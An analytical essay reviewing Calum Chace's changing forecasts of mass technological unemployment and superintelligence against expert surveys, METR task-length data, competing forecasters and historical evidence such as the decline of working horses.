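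AI researchers did better in a 2016 AI Impacts survey. Katja Grace emailed the world's leading AI scientists, and 352 answered, as Alexander recounts in *Through a Glass Darkly*. They estimated when machines would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do each of 32 narrow tasks. On 1 March 2023, Levermore (2023) judged in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* that machines could do ten of the tasks, compared with the roughly nine the researchers had expected.

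Levermore gave the researchers' median forecasts a Brier score of 0.19. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers would have scored 0.26 or 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, or to come 1.5 times as soon. Some of the judgements were subjective, and Levermore thought the number of completed tasks could be anywhere from seven to 15.

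Only about a third of the tasks had become possible, a lower success rate than Chace claimed in either year. But the researchers had given most of the tasks less than a 50% chance, while Chace wrote "will" about nearly everything, so he was overconfident even if he was right half the time. By 2023, AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in robotics and games. This helps explain why office workers began to worry about AI before drivers did.

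The median researcher in the survey also gave a 50% chance that by 2056 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is close to Chace's definition of the economic singularity, which he expected by about 2045 to 2050, so he was only slightly bolder than the experts. But their answers depended on how the question was framed. Asked for the probability that this would happen within 40 years, the researchers gave a median answer of 30%.

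### Superintelligence

Superintelligence has not arrived, and Chace did not expect it to by now. In the 2019 interview he suggested it might come in about 70 years. Progress since then suggests it will come much sooner than that.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that this length was about an hour for the best model of March 2025 and had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That is more than twice as fast as the doubling in Chace's arithmetic, and METR's measure tracks what models can do, which matters more to employers than chip speed. But most of the tasks involve software, and few employers would accept a 50% failure rate.

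Progress in mathematics has been even more dramatic. The week the bet with Hanson fell due, mathematicians were discussing an AI-generated counterexample to a conjecture that had once wrecked Yitang Zhang's doctoral thesis. Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers said it was the first language-model result outside his own area that was big enough for him to have definitely heard of it, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 20, 2026* (2026).

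Some forecasters think superintelligence could be very close. *AI 2027* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which AI surpasses the best human AI researchers in 2027 and becomes superintelligent soon afterwards. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further in *Import AI 477* (2026), writing that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". He also told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in October to expect rapid change. Clark has a stake in one of the companies building this technology, and he acknowledged his own role in what is happening.

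Others are much less convinced. In The Blaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson predicted that AGI "probably won't be here until 2150" and recalled that impressive demonstrations had misled him as a student in 1983. The economist John Quiggin thinks AI may transform fields such as coding and mathematics while leaving many others largely unaffected. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he called this "a bit more plausible" than superintelligent agents taking over the economy, but added that nobody can tell for sure. AI also still has gaps in text-only work. According to two AI models consulted for *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check of one forecaster's predictions, AI could not yet turn a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure with ten hours of first-rate play.

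If the AI Futures Project is even roughly right, AGI will arrive decades earlier than Chace expected, and he may also have been wrong about the order of events. He expected most people to lose their paid work well before machines matched humans at everything, but machines could reach that point while most of today's workers still have their jobs.

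## How has Chace changed his forecasts?

Chace still expects paid work to end before superintelligence arrives, but he now expects both sooner than he used to. He also now thinks most people will keep working almost until machines can do everything. In a 2025 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *From Peak Horse to Peak Human*, he recalled that when he first wrote about AI, in 1980, he expected machines to take over work within a few years.

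### Earlier dates

In 2019, Chace gave the Mixed Migration Review rough dates for both singularities. He later gave new dates to Marissa Geist (2024) of the recruitment company Cielo, then in Forbes, and again in a discussion paper on his website.

| When he said it | Most people can no longer earn money | Superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | "maybe in 30 years", about 2049 | "Perhaps in 70 years", about 2089 |
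| December 2024 | "probably" by 2050, and it could be by 2040 | "a bit later", perhaps soon after |
| September 2025 | 2040 is "a very reasonable possibility" | A few years' gap |
| Mid-2026 | "maybe" in the 2030s | No date |

At face value, Chace's date for the economic singularity moved nine years earlier between 2019 and 2025, and the 2026 version moves it up to another ten years earlier. His date for superintelligence moved much further, from 2089 to the mid-2040s. He also now expects the economic singularity to affect more people. In 2019 he expected half the population or more to be unemployable, and he now expects the great majority to be.

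Chace's real change of mind about jobs may be less than nine years. In *Forecasts should specify the timeframe*, he proposed that rule for everyone, but a forecast also needs a probability. "Maybe" and "a very reasonable possibility" could each mean 30% or 60%. In late 2024 he thought 2050 probable and 2040 only possible, which suggests a best guess in the 2040s.

Chace told Geist that GPT-4 and other large language models had "accelerated my time frames along with everybody else's". The change probably began within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023. The notes to London Futurists' *GPT-4 and the Two Singularities* (2023) include among the topics revised timelines and the idea that human intelligence is easier to replicate than people had supposed.

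Chace also cited a survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers and said that some of its dates had moved from about 2060 to 2040. The survey's new dates were later than he remembered, so they support him less. Katja Grace and her colleagues found that the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task had moved from 2060 to 2047. The date for machines being able to do every occupation, which is closer to Chace's question, was still 2116, down from 2164.

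His method has changed too. In 2019 he based his 30-year forecast on the doubling of computing power. Now he starts from the suggestion by the heads of the leading AI companies that jobs could end this decade, and adds some years. In Forbes, Chace (2025) added them to allow for "human inertia", and in 2026 he added them because some of these company heads have a record of over-optimism. Both are sensible reasons to expect a later date, but neither is a basis for calculating how many years to add.

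### The shrinking gap

In 2019 Chace expected about 40 years between the two singularities, which reassured him. He told the Mixed Migration Review that superintelligence could drive humanity extinct, but that it was decades away and "We've got time to solve this problem". His present dates put the two singularities at most 20 years apart, and he has not become more confident of a solution. In *The Four Cs*, written soon after GPT-4 appeared, he thought it implausible that everyone would stop developing AI or that people could control a superintelligence forever. The remaining possibilities are catastrophe and a superintelligence that chooses to help us, and he hopes for the second.

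Faster progress explains only part of the narrowing. Chace's original order made sense if machines with a single skill could put people out of work for good. He now thinks those people will find other work, so paid work ends only when machines can do practically every job. Such a machine is close to an AGI, and the remaining gap is roughly the time it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky similarly argued in *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI* that people overstate the distance between AI that takes jobs and AI that transforms the world.

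Chace also no longer treats the order of the two events as settled. The notes to the March 2023 podcast include the possibility that superintelligence will come first.

### From one occupation at a time to all at once

In *The ATM automation meme*, an article from early 2017, Chace expected many drivers to lose their jobs within a decade. He expected factory workers, lawyers and nurses to look at them and think, "that is me, in ten years or so". In 2023 he wrote that nobody knew how suddenly the job losses would come. By December 2024 he had decided they would be sudden, telling Geist to expect "more or less full employment until suddenly there's virtually no employment", with the change taking a few months.

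His argument starts from a view he had always held, that automation created jobs in the past by raising demand. Chace now accuses people who expect unemployment to rise profession by profession of what economists call the lump of labour fallacy, the assumption that an economy holds a fixed amount of work, so that each automated job is lost for good. He argues that displaced workers can move into other jobs as long as there are some that machines can't do. In his simplified example, everyone in the world ends up as a plumber. In what he calls the avalanche, machines then learn plumbing too, and people have no jobs left to move into because machines also take any new ones the economy creates.

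By this reasoning, Chace committed the fallacy himself when he imagined millions of drivers stuck on welfare. In 2017 he also argued against a well-known example of the process he now relies on. The economist David Autor had said that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of American bank tellers doubled in 45 years. Chace replied that the growth came mostly from a 1994 law that let banks open branches across state lines. He also calculated that with 40% more branches and a third fewer tellers in each, 600 tellers would become 560, not 1,200. He may well have been right about tellers, but his forecast now depends on the general process being strong enough to keep almost everyone employed for another decade.

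### How sudden could it be?

The argument allows for machines mastering different tasks at different times. They could take over accounting this year and nursing in ten years, provided that the remaining jobs absorb everyone who has to move. But they would have to master the last large group of jobs quickly. If they learned plumbing, childcare and roofing five years apart, unemployment would probably rise in steps, because many people could not switch to the jobs that remained, just as a 60-year-old lawyer is unlikely to become a competent roofer.

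In the discussion paper, Chace suggests that most jobs could disappear quickly, because he thinks machines are kept out of them by the lack of a single ability, common sense. In a scenario set in 2033, which he calls realistic but not the only possibility, several companies release agents with common sense within days of each other. Aggressive firms replace most of their staff, rivals must follow or go bust, and within months most jobs in rich countries have gone. Chace has a business interest in the unreliability of today's agents. He is co-founder and chief marketing officer of Conscium, which Future Around & Find Out described as verifying AI agents before they do something they shouldn't.

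The scenario is plausible for office work, because a company can copy software in seconds. It is less plausible for manual work, because someone has to build the robots. About 163 million Americans have jobs. If half of them did manual work, and each robot, working day and night, replaced four people, employers would need about 20 million robots. American factories take roughly two years to build that many cars and trucks. Manufacturers could build the robots in advance, but then everybody would see the change coming.

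Chace also needs to explain why human inertia would delay automation for years and then give way in months. His answer is competition, but firms compete today and still adopt AI slowly. He told the Future of Life Institute that some professions would win legal protection from machines, but only temporarily, because a country that protected them would fall behind. His example was an Indian minister who promised to keep driverless cars out but, he said, had to reverse the decision within a week. But some protection, such as New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol, lasts much longer.

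Some customers will prefer a person to a machine. Chace replies that handmade goods carry prestige only while they are rare, so they can't support everyone, and that nobody will pay a stranger for company when all their friends have free time. His argument works for handbags but less well for childcare, where parents may want a human regardless of prestige. If enough people feel that way, some of the last human jobs will disappear slowly or not at all.

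### Wages and horses

Wages should give an earlier warning than unemployment. If millions of office workers retrain as plumbers, plumbers' pay will fall unless people want far more plumbing, which they might, since they would be spending less on everything that machines produce. Once machines can do plumbing too, the cost of a machine limits what a person can charge. Slate Star Codex's *Technological Unemployment* (2018) imagines androids so cheap that nobody who wants more than a dollar an hour can find work. A person could still find work at 90 cents, but couldn't live on it. As machines get cheaper, this limit falls, and people stop working when it drops below the minimum wage or what they need to live on. That could take years unless the price of machines collapses suddenly.

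Chace says he has never heard a sensible reply to his point that machines will do the new jobs too. Economists reply with comparative advantage: even if machines are better at everything, their number is limited, so their owners will use them where they are most valuable and leave the rest to people. But this doesn't protect people's pay, because the work left to them can be worth very little, as happened with working horses.

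The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark, whom Slate Star Codex quotes. By then railways had long since taken over long-distance haulage and steam engines drove the machinery, but horses still ploughed fields and pulled wagons and carriages over short distances. This fits the first half of Chace's argument well, since horses lost some of their jobs and there was more work than ever in the ones that remained. Then the internal combustion engine replaced horses in those jobs too. Clark points out that there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but that wage no longer covered the cost of feed.

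The second half of the argument fits less well. Clark put the number left in 1924 at just under two million, so it took 23 years to fall by about 40%, a steep decline but too gradual to call an avalanche.

Chace's figures for the number of horses in America have changed. He used to say that there were 25 million in 1900. He now says that the number peaked in 1915, at what he has variously put at between 21.5 and 22.5 million, and has since fallen to two million. The fall is very large on any of these figures, but it took decades. Software spreads faster than tractors did, so people might have less time than horses had. However, people can vote to tax the machines.

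### What could count against him?

Chace's old account was easy to check because it predicted that drivers would lose their jobs first. His new one predicts full employment until shortly before mass unemployment. Chace explains the lack of data for his thesis by saying that "the transition has not started yet". Hanson also expects full employment for now, so today's unemployment rate can't show which of them is right. His reason is the opposite of Chace's, though. Econlib (2011) quotes him as saying that automation displaces jobs slowly, with no sudden threshold ahead. Econlib replied that a long S-curve can look like a straight line near the bottom.

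The avalanche theory would be wrong if lasting unemployment rose steadily for ten years while people still did many jobs better than machines, though Chace's older account would then be much more plausible. The fall in employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI is therefore some evidence against the avalanche theory if those people have stayed out of work, but not if they have found other jobs.

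Chace also expects people to change jobs faster and faster. In his 2033 scenario, a typical worker's job description changes once in one year, twice the next and four times the year after. Statisticians can measure how fast the mix of jobs is changing, and by 2025 the pace had increased only slightly. The strongest evidence against his forecast would be several years in which machines could do nearly every job more cheaply than people but most people still earned a living. In his discussion paper, Chace asks readers to suggest a measure that would help forecast the date, so he does not seem to have one he trusts.

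Chace cites one forecast that disagrees with his. In a 2026 paper, economists expected labour force participation to fall permanently by 2050, "but only by 13%", which Chace takes as a sign that they are still largely in denial. A 13% fall from the current American rate of 61.8% would leave about 54% of people aged 16 and over in the labour force, or about 49% if he means 13 percentage points. Part of any fall would come from an ageing population. The forecasters also gave separate figures for rapid AI progress, and Chace does not say whether the 13% assumes it.

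Even so, the forecast falls far short of the economic singularity. Economists may also disagree widely, since an average fall of 13% could mean that they all expect a modest decline or that one in eight expects nobody to work. They are paying more attention than Chace's complaint suggests. The notes to a 2026 episode of his podcast, London Futurists, link to a call from 16 Nobel laureates and other researchers to prepare for AI's effects on the economy.

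### Why driverless cars raised no alarm

*Whatever happened to self-driving cars*, an episode of Chace's podcast London Futurists, returned to the missed warning. According to its notes, driving turned out to be much harder to automate than expected, so most people came to see driverless cars as an over-hyped failure. GPT-4 served as the warning instead. Chace later compared the story to the boy who cried wolf, because people had been promising since at least 2016 that driverless cars would arrive the following year, and few were listening when they did.

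Chace told Geist that everyone had expected drivers to be the first to lose their jobs to AI, but translators and writers of simple marketing copy had lost theirs instead, and "nobody saw that coming". This is unfair to him, because he had forecast that multinationals would start replacing their translators in 2017. He now says nobody can predict the order in which AI will automate jobs.

Chace now says there may be no early warning. If displaced drivers and translators find other work, there will be no large group of unemployed people to frighten everyone else. In the 2033 scenario, almost no one sees the change coming until early 2032, and governments have to plan in a rush.

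### From basic income to abundance

Chace still supports paying people who have no jobs, but he now favours larger payments and no longer wants everyone to receive the same amount. In 2016 his happy scenario for the 2030s was the smooth introduction of universal basic income (UBI) around the world. By early 2017 he wanted people to have a decent income rather than mere subsistence. In Forbes, he objected to "universal" because a single mother with a disabled child needs more than a young person starting out, and to "basic" because an economy rich enough to do without human labour should offer much more than the minimum. He still thinks UBI has "the germ of the right idea", as he told the Future of Life Institute, and he would like to see a "universal generous income", an idea he credits to Elon Musk.

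He thinks abundance will make this affordable. Labour is the largest cost of most products, so removing it should make them much cheaper, and he expects solar power and more efficient production to reduce costs further. If a good life costs very little, governments can provide one for everybody with only a light tax on the people who own the machines. He thinks the owners will accept this, partly because their assets would be worthless without customers. Hanson's objection to the first edition, that rich people can sell to one another, applies here too. Chace concedes that land, energy and raw materials will still cost something. Land matters a great deal, because building houses cheaply doesn't create more room for them in a city like London.

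Chace cites the pandemic to argue that a generous income is not yet affordable, because paying people to stay at home nearly bankrupted many countries. But those people stopped producing, whereas in the avalanche of job losses he describes, machines would produce more than the workers they replaced, so there would be plenty to tax from the start. Prices are the greater difficulty, because rents and mortgages would not fall to almost nothing in the few months he allows for most jobs to disappear. The first payments would therefore have to cover today's cost of living, and the tax on the machines' owners would be heavy.
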